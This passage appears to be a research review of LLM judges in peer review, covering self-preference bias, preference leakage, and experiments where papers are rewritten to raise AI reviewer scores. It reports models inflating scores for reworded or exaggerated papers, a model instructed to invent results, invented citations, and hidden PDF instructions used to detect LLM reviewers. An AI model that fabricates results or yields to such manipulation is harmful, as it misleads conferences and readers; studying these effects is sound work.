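| Ratio | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench | IFEval |
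|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine judges' overall ratios | 1.79 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Most predictable quarter of outputs | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Judge said it wrote the output | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Judge said it did not | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

The first row is a simple average of the published figures. The other rows may weight the judges differently, so the first row is only a rough baseline.

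On LiveCodeBench, the judges still favored their own programs when the comparison was limited to very predictable programs. The size of the ratio, 1.48, is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval (1.10 to 2.61) is entirely above 1, so familiarity does not explain all of the bias on code. The other two sets of tasks provide much less evidence, because the nine judges had almost no self-preference on HealthBench to begin with and only a little on IFEval. The self-preference on IFEval disappeared in the most predictable group, as expected if familiarity caused it.

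The comparison is also coarse, because a judge's own programs may still be the most predictable within the most predictable quarter. GPT-oss-120B also has a large influence, with an overall ratio of 6.0 on LiveCodeBench compared with an average of 1.27 for the other eight judges.

The LiveCodeBench results differed more sharply with recognition. The judges overrated programs they said they had written and underrated the rest. On IFEval, the ratios for claimed and unclaimed outputs were close enough that chance could explain the gap. On HealthBench, the judges were harsher on unclaimed outputs but did not overrate claimed ones.

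Even the LiveCodeBench result does not prove that recognition causes leniency, because a judge may be more willing to say it wrote a program if it thinks the program works. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to change who the judge thinks wrote the program without changing the program itself, as the swapped labels did for summaries.

### Judges and the models they helped to train

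A judge can also favor text by a different model that learned from the judge's answers. Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers by a larger one, the teacher. If the student picks up the teacher's habits, the teacher may overrate the student's answers when acting as judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The first three models then compared the trained copies' answers to two sets of chat questions and judged which were better.

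For each student in a contest, the leakage score compares the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from both teachers. Suppose each teacher says that its own student wins 60% of the time, and the other teacher puts that student's win rate at 40%. The average is 50%, so the teacher's figure is 10/50 = 20% too high. The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students. The results, in percent, were:

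| Teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1 | 1.7 |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and LLaMA did not favor their own students over each other's, so teaching a student is not enough to create a preference. The two models may write similarly, which would lead each to rate the other's students about as highly as its own.

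The researchers also tested the GPT-4o and Gemini students with other judges. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when close relatives of the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo, judged, and to 2.8% with more distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is evidence of family preference, but only between closely related models.

The judges could not reliably identify their students' work. Asked to pick out its own student's answer from two, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and LLaMA 30%, when guessing would give 50%. Yet a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students' answers therefore carried traces of their teachers, but recognition, at least the kind a model can report, cannot explain why the judges favored them.

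To identify the traces, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. (The 17.5% baseline is lower than before because Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge.) For LLaMA and Gemini, the scores fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%.

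Style probably contributes, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. All three rewrites lowered the GPT-4o and Gemini score considerably, so part of the drop may come from having one model reword everything, whatever its instructions. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote answers by two Llama models in a single "attractive" style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. It is unclear whether rewording could protect real reviews, because it may also change what a text says.

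Leakage was smallest in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, and larger in writing and programming. Reviewing a paper is more like writing and programming, because it involves many judgments without a definite answer.

### Did human ratings teach a taste for assured answers?

Most chatbots are first trained on large amounts of text, then go through a second stage called post-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer fluent, assured answers even when they are no more accurate, the chatbot will learn to write them, and it might then also favor them when it acts as a judge.

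The last step is the uncertain one, because a model that learns to write in a certain way may not give higher scores to text written that way. The most relevant evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested models before and after post-training. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 25.6% to 0.2%. If post-training were the main source of self-preference, the second figure should have been higher.

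But this comparison is weak evidence on whether models prefer writing that sounds confident, because it measured whether a model favored its own answers over another model's, and both sets of answers may have sounded equally confident. Post-training also makes a model better at following judging instructions, so some of the 25.6% may have come from failures to follow those instructions rather than from bias.

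The trained preference is not always for confident text, as an example from Wataoka and colleagues shows. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own more cautious one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 rewards answers that follow the policies it learned in training. Those policies may favor confidence or caution, depending on the situation.

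Chen and colleagues also trained two different models on the same data, and the self-preference of both declined. This fits the idea that training shapes a judge's stylistic preferences, since models trained on the same data should differ less in the styles they prefer. The result does not show which parts of the training matter. A direct test of the role of human ratings would compare how one model judges confident and hedged versions of the same text before and after training on those ratings.

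### When a bad judge looks like a biased one

A model that writes a wrong answer to a difficult question often cannot tell good answers from bad ones on that question. If it then votes for its own wrong answer, the cause may be ignorance rather than favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, developed a control for this:

1. Choose a question that the judge answered wrongly, and a reference answer from another model that is right.
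2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and measure the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a panel or another model rated the answer below the reference. The judge wrote neither answer in the second vote, so that vote shows how often the judge makes this kind of mistake without self-preference.

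The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs of answers, 16 models and nine datasets. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. A few examples, in percent:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
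|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN summaries | 46.8 | −22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4 | +23.3 |

The summaries come from the original self-recognition study. On those that GPT-5 rated worse than the reference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 now appear to be biased against their own summaries. This seriously weakens the claim that recognition makes models favor their own text, because the favoritism may not exist in the data that first suggested it.

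The control also resolves a disagreement about model size. Chen and colleagues found that small models favored themselves most, with a bias of 41.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest, and 2.1% for the 14B version. But if Qwen2.5 0.5B's answers deserve to beat a much larger model's 8% of the time, a judge that chooses at random will pick them 50% of the time and seem to overrate them by 42 points. With the new control, the smallest model's excess preference for its own answers on the same set of chat questions was −0.2 points. In several tasks, the remaining bias was largest in the larger models.

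The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. If the other models' summaries were better than GPT-3.5's, even a fair judge would vote for them more often, and GPT-3.5 would appear biased against its own summaries. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, and that other ways of choosing the substitutes gave consistent results. These checks make a large error less likely, but they are weakest for summaries, where a model judged which answers were worse.

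The control also removes any general preference the judge has for machine-written text. A judge that favors confident, fluent wrong answers from every model will vote for its own wrong answer and for the substitute equally often, so the subtraction gives zero. The study therefore suggests that most measured self-preference is not favoritism toward the judge's own text, but it does not show that the judges ignore fluency.

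More specifically, a model may judge poorly because it repeats the mistake it made as an author. A model that wrongly gets 12 as the answer to a problem will mark 12 as correct, whoever wrote it. If the substitute's wrong answer is 15, the control will count this repeated error as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also ran the control with only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

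GPT-5 may repeat its own mistakes when it judges code, which could still explain part of its very high ratio. In one comparison, Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5's program and a competitor's had failed, and GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote its program, it may misread it the same way as a judge, and only its own program will match that reading.

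More reasoning should reduce the bias if carelessness causes it, but so far it has not done so reliably. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged IFEval more accurately than in its default setting (92% compared with 84%), but its self-preference ratio was 1.63 instead of 0.98, though the uncertainty is large enough that this may not be a real increase. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered the bias in some models and raised it in others.

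### Which explanations fit research papers?

None of the experiments on these explanations used whole manuscripts. The explanations do make different predictions about papers, however.

| Explanation | Tested on | An LLM reviewer would overrate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | News summaries, code, instructions, medical chat | papers it wrote itself |
| Familiarity | Chat answers, code, instructions, medical chat | predictable prose by any author |
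| Shared training | Chat answers | papers by closely related models |
| Human ratings | Chat answers, indirectly | assured papers |
| Poor judging | Chat answers, summaries, translation, mathematics, code | flawed papers by any author |

Earlier experiments with abstracts and papers did not test the causes, but two results count against self-recognition. In Żatuchin's analysis, models chose their own abstracts no more often than those of other models. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite favored the machine-written papers most, although it had not helped write them. Both results fit either familiarity or a shared preference for some other feature of machine-written text.

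Familiarity does not explain every result. Claude Opus 5's prose should be fairly predictable to Claude Sonnet 4.6, since both models come from the same developer. Yet Sonnet 4.6 scored even Opus 5's confident rewrites below the original papers, though the rewrites' missing references to appendices may have outweighed any benefit from familiar wording.

If human ratings taught models to favor assured answers, we would expect models to penalize hedged papers, as they do. But they may also have learned this penalty from published reviews and papers, much as they seem to have learned to associate famous universities with success.

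Poor judging best fits the evidence on whole papers. Alharbi's two models missed most of the errors he had inserted, and GPT-4o barely reacted to missing methods. A reviewer like this will overrate weak papers whether machines or people wrote them.

These experiments on short chat answers may exaggerate the bias in paper reviews. Most of them showed the judge two answers side by side, which is unusual in reviewing, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on IFEval was much stronger in side-by-side comparisons.

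The length of research papers could strengthen a model's preference for its own text. On LiveCodeBench, the average self-preference ratio of all twelve judges was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. A research paper is usually much longer than these programs, and a reviewer has no hidden tests to check most of the paper's claims.

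## Can authors raise their scores by writing for the model?

Authors can often raise a language model's score without doing new research. The gains range from almost nothing to more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the largest came from testing several versions on a reviewing model and keeping the best. Some of the gain can be legitimate, because revision also fixes real problems.

### The review-and-revise loop

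An author can ask a chatbot to review a finished draft, revise it to answer the criticisms, and then review it again. ICML encourages the first step, and for 2026 it offered authors a tool that gave them a model's feedback before the deadline. Revising a paper this way is normal academic practice, unlike hiding instructions to the reviewing model in the manuscript, which most conferences prohibit.

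Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, express the loop as a formula, which in words is

next draft = edit(current draft, review of current draft)

Repeatedly revising a paper against one model's reviews can still raise its score from a different model if both respond to the same features.

Hatzel and colleagues see a risk from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model's score might track quality reasonably well while authors ignore it, but less well once they write to raise it.

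A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that scores depend on a paper's quality, its framing (how it presents its claims) and chance, and that the three are unrelated. Then

correlation between score and quality = Q / √(Q² + F² + E²)

where Q, F and E are the standard deviations, in points, that quality, framing and chance each add to the scores. If Q and E are both 1 and F is 0.3, the correlation is 0.69. If some authors then optimize their framing and others do not, F might rise to 1, and the correlation falls to 0.58. If every author gained the same amount, the ranking would not change, but a fixed acceptance threshold would let in more papers.

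A higher score after revision can mean three things:

- The science improved. For example, the review pointed out a missing control experiment and the author ran it.
- The exposition improved. The evidence is the same, but a reader can follow it more easily.
- Only the score improved. A careful reader would think no better of the paper, but the model does.

### Rewriting everything except the evidence

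*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested how far presentation alone can raise a score. The researchers took more than 500 unpublished preprints that language models had given middling scores. An automated system could rewrite each paper's framing, such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, and rephrase the description of methods and results. It had to leave the data, tables, figures, equations and numerical results unchanged.

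The system revised each paper for up to eight rounds, using the model's reviews as feedback, and kept a new version only if its reviews were more favorable. Each score was the average of three reviews on ICLR's ten-point scale, and a gain of at least one point counted as a success.

| Reviewer | Before | After | Gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
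| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |

Across the three models, the average gain was 1.21 points and the average success rate was 75.1%. A success did not necessarily turn a rejection into an acceptance, which required a score of at least 6. With both Claude models, revised papers still scored below 6 on average.

Most of this gain required repeated revision. On a smaller set of papers, a single rewrite based on one round of reviews added only 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5, while the full system added 1.53 and 1.02. Repeated revision without deliberately aiming for a higher score, which is closest to what an ordinary author might do, added 0.90 and 0.55, more than half of the full system's gains.

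Yang and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain the gains, because a paper's repeated scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points. This argument is weaker for the Claude models, which ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, so repeated reviews of an identical file understate how much a trivial edit might move the score. A system that tries several versions and keeps the highest-scoring one could gain from wording that happens to suit one model.

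Wording that raises one model's scores by luck should not raise a different model's, so the tests on other reviewers are better evidence. The table shows the gains on a subset of the papers.

| Model used for rewriting | Reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reviewed by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
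| GPT-5 mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

Scores rose by an average of 1.42 points when the same model rewrote and reviewed the papers and by 0.88 when the models differed, so about 60% of the gain remained with a different reviewer. Yang and colleagues link the difference to self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own text. But a system that searches for versions one model scores highly would raise that model's scores more than another's even if no model had this tendency.

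The gains also carried over to other review forms. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed papers rewritten for the ICLR form, their scores rose by 1.20 points on that form, 0.60 on the NeurIPS form and 0.53 on the ICML form. The last two forms use a six-point scale, so all three gains are between 11% and 13% of the available range.

### Did the papers still make the same claims?

To check that the content had survived, three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original. They graded five aspects from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), and a pair passed if its grades averaged at least 8 out of 10 in total. Only 20 of the 30 pairs passed. The average grades were:

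| Aspect | Grade |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

A grade of 0.97 means that the main claims were, on average, partly different, so Yang and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the scientific content remained unchanged. Their check also had no control pairs, such as papers before and after light copyediting, to show how strict the annotators were. But changed claims do not justify higher soundness grades from the models, since drawing stronger conclusions from the same experiments does not make a paper sounder.

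Yang and colleagues describe one paper whose score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 3 to 6 although the research had not improved. Its grades for soundness, presentation and contribution rose from 2 to 3. The first review had criticized the paper for using only two datasets. The revised paper called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes". The next review repeated the phrase as a strength and criticized the narrow testing more mildly.

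One gain in the same example was more legitimate. The first review complained that the paper did not analyze how much computation its method needs. Yang and colleagues count the disappearance of this complaint as a sign of manipulation, but the revised discussion included that analysis, and a reviewer should drop a criticism that the author has answered.

The reviewing models responded more predictably when a rewrite emphasized a paper's strengths than when it defended against criticism. Another model compared the reviews before and after each round of rewriting and found that praise increased in 86.1% of rounds, but criticism became harsher in 31.6%. Criticism also became harsher in about one in six of the rounds that raised the overall score, so a reader who looks only at the score could miss new objections.

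Rewriting also had limits. Scores leveled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset. Missing evidence therefore had some effect on the scores, however well the authors framed the rest.

### Rewording only the abstract

A much smaller change can also raise scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical conference paper's text. In their main test, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed 80 rejected submissions, half written by people for ICLR 2025 and half by AI systems for Agents4Science 2025.

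For each paper, a model searched for a higher-scoring abstract by rewording the original without changing its meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, or exaggerating the contribution. The final comparison used eight reviews of the original and eight of the changed version. The change counted as a success if it raised the average score and a one-sided test gave p < 0.05.

With the best of the three methods for each paper, about 38% of attempts succeeded. The successful papers gained 1.31 points on average with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. These averages leave out the failures, and if the other papers' scores did not change, the average gains over all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. Counting only significant gains also exaggerates their size, since a small real gain is more likely to reach significance when chance adds to it.

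Each paper also had three chances to succeed by luck. If rewording had no effect, three independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false success for 14% of papers. The 38% is well above that, which is good evidence of a real effect. Li and colleagues also report that scores rose for more than 60% of papers if they ignore the significance test. That figure means little by itself, because if an original and three new versions were equally good, one of the new ones would have the highest average 75% of the time, ignoring ties.

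The successes are not directly comparable with the 75.1% for whole papers, because Yang and colleagues required a gain of one point, however consistent the individual reviews were. Li and colleagues accepted a smaller gain if it was statistically significant.

The grades for soundness and contribution rose more than the grade for presentation, even though an abstract adds no evidence and a better one should mainly affect presentation. The new abstracts were no more predictable to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and those written from a summary were slightly less predictable. This counts against the idea that familiar wording raised the scores, although text predictable to GPT-2 XL may not be predictable to the reviewers.

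Abstracts written for one model or prompt often raised scores with another too, though less reliably than with the original. When scores did rise, the gains were about as large as with the original.

The evidence for journal papers is weaker. Li and colleagues tested 20 *Nature Communications* articles, in which the abstract makes up only about 1.5% of the text. New abstracts succeeded for four articles (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and one (5%) with GPT-5.4 mini. A 5% significance test would produce one success in 20 by chance.

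### Ten rounds of editing without choosing the best

*Review Arcade*, from May 2026, tests the loop on more papers than the other experiments and includes a control they lack. Hatzel and colleagues used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by several language-processing conferences. About a third had been rejected. Reviewers score papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

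The study first checked whether six models, each with five prompts, agreed with human reviewers. The best combination, GPT-OSS-120B with one of the prompts, missed the average human score by 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for guessing 2.5 for every paper.

Qwen3.6-35B's scores correlated slightly more strongly with human scores (0.28, averaged over the prompts) than human reviewers' scores did with each other (0.26). But the method favors the model, because the researchers compared each model score with the closest human score for that paper, while a human reviewer's score often had only one other score to be compared with.

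Individual scores were also unstable. When the four open-weight models reviewed the same paper three times with the same prompt, the scores varied for 40.5% of papers and differed by more than half a point for 22.1%. Changing the prompt often made the models much more lenient or much stricter, and no prompt was best for every model.

In the loop, Qwen3.6-35B both reviewed and edited the papers for ten rounds. It had one of three instructions: make only cosmetic changes, improve the paper in general, or do whatever would get it accepted, including inventing results. As a control, it also reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly. The table gives the percentage of papers whose score had changed by the end.

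| Editing | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 44.7 | 28.2 |
| Cosmetic changes | 36.0 | 41.7 | 22.4 |
| General improvement | 30.6 | 44.1 | 25.3 |
| Anything, including invented results | 35.6 | 35.9 | 28.5 |

Hatzel and colleagues emphasize that cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% scored higher with no editing, so only about 9 percentage points can be credited to the edits. An author whose score rises after revision therefore has little reason to credit the revision. Overall, cosmetic editing had a statistically significant but small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was larger for rejected papers, of which 42% scored higher and 19% scored lower.

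Allowing the model to invent results did not raise scores more than cosmetic editing did. The model mostly added detail about methods instead of fabricating evidence. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training kept it from inventing results, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper.

The cosmetic edits mainly clarified and reorganized passages, which may have made some papers easier to read. Humans did not review the edited versions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the score gain reflects better exposition. The researchers also did not test whether the edits raised scores from other models.

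### Where more rewriting stops helping

In the August 2026 rhetoric experiment, Li and colleagues rewrote each of the 120 papers once with all six positive changes, such as stressing the evidence and stating novelty firmly. They then tested two ways of rewriting the papers again. One used a review of the first rewrite to guide the second, and the other repeated the rewriting instructions. The table gives the average gain over the original across five reviewing models, under an ordinary prompt and a stricter one that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings.

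| | Claude Opus 4.8, ordinary | Claude Opus 4.8, strict | GPT-5.5, ordinary | GPT-5.5, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined rewrite | +0.289 | +0.463 | +0.021 | +0.045 |
| Second rewrite guided by a review | +0.396 | +0.557 | +0.015 | +0.032 |
| Guided minus unguided second rewrite | −0.008 | −0.067 | −0.035 | −0.042 |

Combined rewriting raised scores when Claude Opus 4.8 did it but barely changed them when GPT-5.5 did. The effect also varied by reviewer. Under the ordinary prompt, Opus 4.8's rewrites raised scores from GPT-5 mini by 0.47 points but scores from GPT-5.5 by only 0.09, while GPT-5.5's rewrites lowered scores from Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.14.

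A second rewrite that used feedback from a review was not reliably better than one that did not. The differences are small, and the two procedures started from separately written first versions, so the results do not show that feedback does harm. They do suggest that most of the additional gain came from rewriting again rather than from the review's advice.

A second unguided rewrite raised Opus 4.8's average gain under the ordinary prompt from 0.289 points to 0.410, but a third added little. GPT-5.5's gain was only 0.080 points after three rewrites.

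These gains are much smaller than the 1.21 points from presentation-only revision. GPT-5 mini, a reviewer in both experiments, also raised its scores less for Opus 4.8's combined rewrites (0.47 points) than in Yang and colleagues' experiment (0.91 points). One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' system discarded versions that did worse, while the rhetoric experiment and *Review Arcade* kept every rewrite. Yang and colleagues also left out high-scoring papers, which have less room to rise.

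### When revision improves the paper

The same loop can make a paper better. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, DeepSeek-R1's average score after one revision rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 rejected machine-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 rejected human-written papers. Both averages crossed the acceptance threshold of 6.

Some of this rise was probably regression to the mean. If half of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between papers, reviewing the unrevised papers again would have raised scores by about 0.21 points for the machine-written papers and 0.14 for the human-written ones.

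Li and colleagues also had people check whether the revisions of the 22 machine-written papers had fixed the problems raised in the reviews. They set aside 56 problems that no change to the text could solve and found improvement in 81 of the remaining 174 (47%). This is direct evidence that revision can improve a paper as well as its score, and it supports their suggestion that such reviews could help people who are new to research.

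However, more than half of the fixable problems showed no improvement, and the 56 other problems also remained. The model still accepted all 22 papers after at most one more revision. The check covered only machine-written papers, so it does not show how well such revisions would serve human authors.

### Who gains and who loses

A conference accepts a limited number of papers, so if model scores influence its decisions, an author who spends an extra month on experiments may lose a place to one who spends an afternoon on framing. Yang and colleagues point out that this changes authors' incentives even if nobody intends to cheat.

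It is also hard to tell which authors are cheating. Comparing a paper more explicitly with earlier work can help readers understand it or exaggerate its novelty. As Yang and colleagues note, that depends on whether the framing matches the science, which nobody can judge from the wording alone.

Money is only a small barrier. In the experiment on abstracts, searching for a better abstract cost about $1 and took five minutes for a conference paper. Spending about 17 times as much on one paper that the cheaper search had not helped much raised its score by roughly another point. Li and colleagues conclude that richer authors will have an advantage. That is plausible, but a single selected paper is weak evidence of how much a larger budget usually helps. The rhetoric experiment suggests that the choice of rewriting model could matter at least as much as the budget.

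Weak papers may benefit more than strong ones. In the abstract experiment, more than half of the attempts succeeded for papers the model had first scored below 4, compared with fewer than 30% for those scored from 4 up to 7. Regression to the mean may explain part of this difference. But if weak papers do gain more, rewriting makes them harder to distinguish from better papers by score.

Faithful rewording may also help people who write their own papers more than those who use a model. Rewording that kept the meaning, or a new abstract based on a summary, succeeded more often for human-written papers. Exaggeration succeeded more often for machine-written papers that had low initial scores. Li and colleagues suggest that rewording helped machine-written papers less because they were already close to the style that the reviewing models score highly.

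Authors who describe their work cautiously are likely to receive lower scores. Yang and colleagues allowed edits that removed self-critical wording and even open admissions that the experiments were insufficient. Removing those admissions may raise a paper's score, but readers then learn less about the work.

For authors writing in a second language, polishing the English alone probably adds little to a model's score, because models barely penalized non-native-sounding but grammatical English in the earlier experiments. It may still help with human readers. A model can also explain how papers in a field usually present their contributions, which an author without experienced colleagues might not know.

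The model may change what these authors mean. In Yang and colleagues' human check, main claims changed more than any other part of the papers, and an author working in a second language may find it harder to notice that the model has overstated a result. None of the experiments described here compared authors by first language, so they cannot show whether the loop narrows or widens the gap between native and non-native writers.

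## What happens when models both write and review research?

When a model reviews papers that other models wrote, its biases can affect which papers a research system produces and which ones a conference accepts. Several research systems and one conference have already used models to both write and review papers. By simple arithmetic, even a small bias could noticeably change which papers succeed, but nobody has yet traced a bias through a complete cycle of writing, reviewing and training.

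### The AI Scientist and its built-in reviewer

The AI Scientist is a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and then reviews it. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version, whose reviewer used GPT-4o and the NeurIPS guidelines. On 500 papers from ICLR 2022, the reviewer's scores correlated more closely with the average human score (0.18) than two human reviewers' scores correlated with each other (0.14).

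That comparison favors the model, because an average is less noisy than a single score and therefore easier to match. If two people's scores have a correlation of 0.14, one person's score should have this correlation with the average of three others:

0.14 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.14)) = 0.21

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe a newer version. Its Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper, then makes a decision in the role of an area chair. They tested it on human-written ICLR papers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of papers ICLR accepted that the reviewer also accepts and the share ICLR rejected that it also rejects.

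| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The model was about as accurate as people by this measure, but it made the opposite mistakes. It accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, so a research system that relied on it alone would let many weak papers through. The test does not show how well the model judges machine-written papers.

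Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to compare papers written by different models. Papers by newer models scored higher, and they concluded that better models write better papers. That is plausible, but newer models may also write in a style that the reviewer scores more highly, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

In the system's best-known test, people selected and reviewed the papers. Lu and colleagues chose three machine-written papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, based on their topic, working code and formatting. Human reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which was above the average acceptance threshold. Lu and colleagues then withdrew it, as they had planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

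A more recent system also relied on people. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers used a set of AI agents to extend a method for training neural networks. The researchers thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript before submitting it to ALIFE 2026, which accepted it as a main conference talk. The acceptance is evidence that such systems can help produce publishable work, but not that they can do so alone.

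### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for AI-written papers, came closer to having models both write and review research. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Only the 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, and the organizers accepted 48. The models' scores eliminated the other 174 papers (69%), and no human expert checked whether any of those were good.

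The three models' average scores were 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. Gemini's leniency did not change the ranking much, but it helped more papers reach the fixed threshold. If its scores had averaged 3.0 like Claude's, the combined score of a typical paper would have been 0.41 points lower.

Gemini's scores for the 79 papers differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points. Part of that gap arises because the papers were chosen for their high model scores, which tends to select papers the models overrated. But some of Gemini's praise was clearly excessive. It called one paper "technically flawless", while the expert suspected its authors had reported only their positive results.

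In addition, 56% of the submissions cited at least one work that an automated search could not find. Some of these references may exist, but the organizers consider invented references a widespread problem.

The results do not suggest that the process strongly favored fully automated research. Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. About seven such papers were accepted, compared with about eleven expected at the overall acceptance rate, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Human experts also influenced the final decisions.

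*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an automated research system whose developers submitted a paper to the Agents4Science conference to get feedback from its AI reviewers. The conference does not seem to have become a regular event yet. In August 2026 its website, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, still presented the first edition.

### How ICML matched papers and reviewers

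Sharma and colleagues warned that ICML's two policies for 2026 could amplify any bias in LLM-assisted reviews toward LLM-assisted papers, because the policies match authors with reviewers who share their attitude to LLMs.

Under ICML's policy, authors say whether they require reviewers to follow Policy A, which bans LLMs, or allow Policy B, which permits limited use. If authors require Policy A, their paper gets only reviewers who must follow it. If they allow Policy B, it can get both kinds of reviewer. ICML does not match reviewers to papers by how the papers were written.

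The rule would make machine-written papers more likely to receive LLM-assisted reviews only if authors who write with LLMs are also more likely to allow them in reviewing. This is plausible, partly because a reviewer who co-wrote a paper that requires Policy A, which bans LLMs in reviewing, must also be willing to follow it. A researcher who insists on reviewing with an LLM therefore cannot ban LLMs from the reviews of their own paper.

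Matching reviewers to papers by policy probably adds little to the advantage of LLM-assisted papers. Suppose that half of all papers allow Policy B, that 60% of these and 40% of the others are LLM-assisted, and that reviewers who use LLMs write half of the reviews for papers that allow Policy B and none of the reviews for the others. LLM-assisted papers would then get 30% of their reviews from LLM users, compared with 25% if ICML ignored the authors' choices. If each of those reviews gave LLM-assisted papers an extra 0.1 points, the matching would raise their average advantage from 0.025 to 0.03 points.

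General leniency could matter more, because it would benefit every paper that allowed Policy B. ICML planned to compensate for systematic score differences between the policies, but its randomized comparison found almost no difference in average scores.

To catch reviewers who broke the ban, Agarwal and colleagues hid text in the PDFs instructing any model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. ICML deleted the offending reviews.

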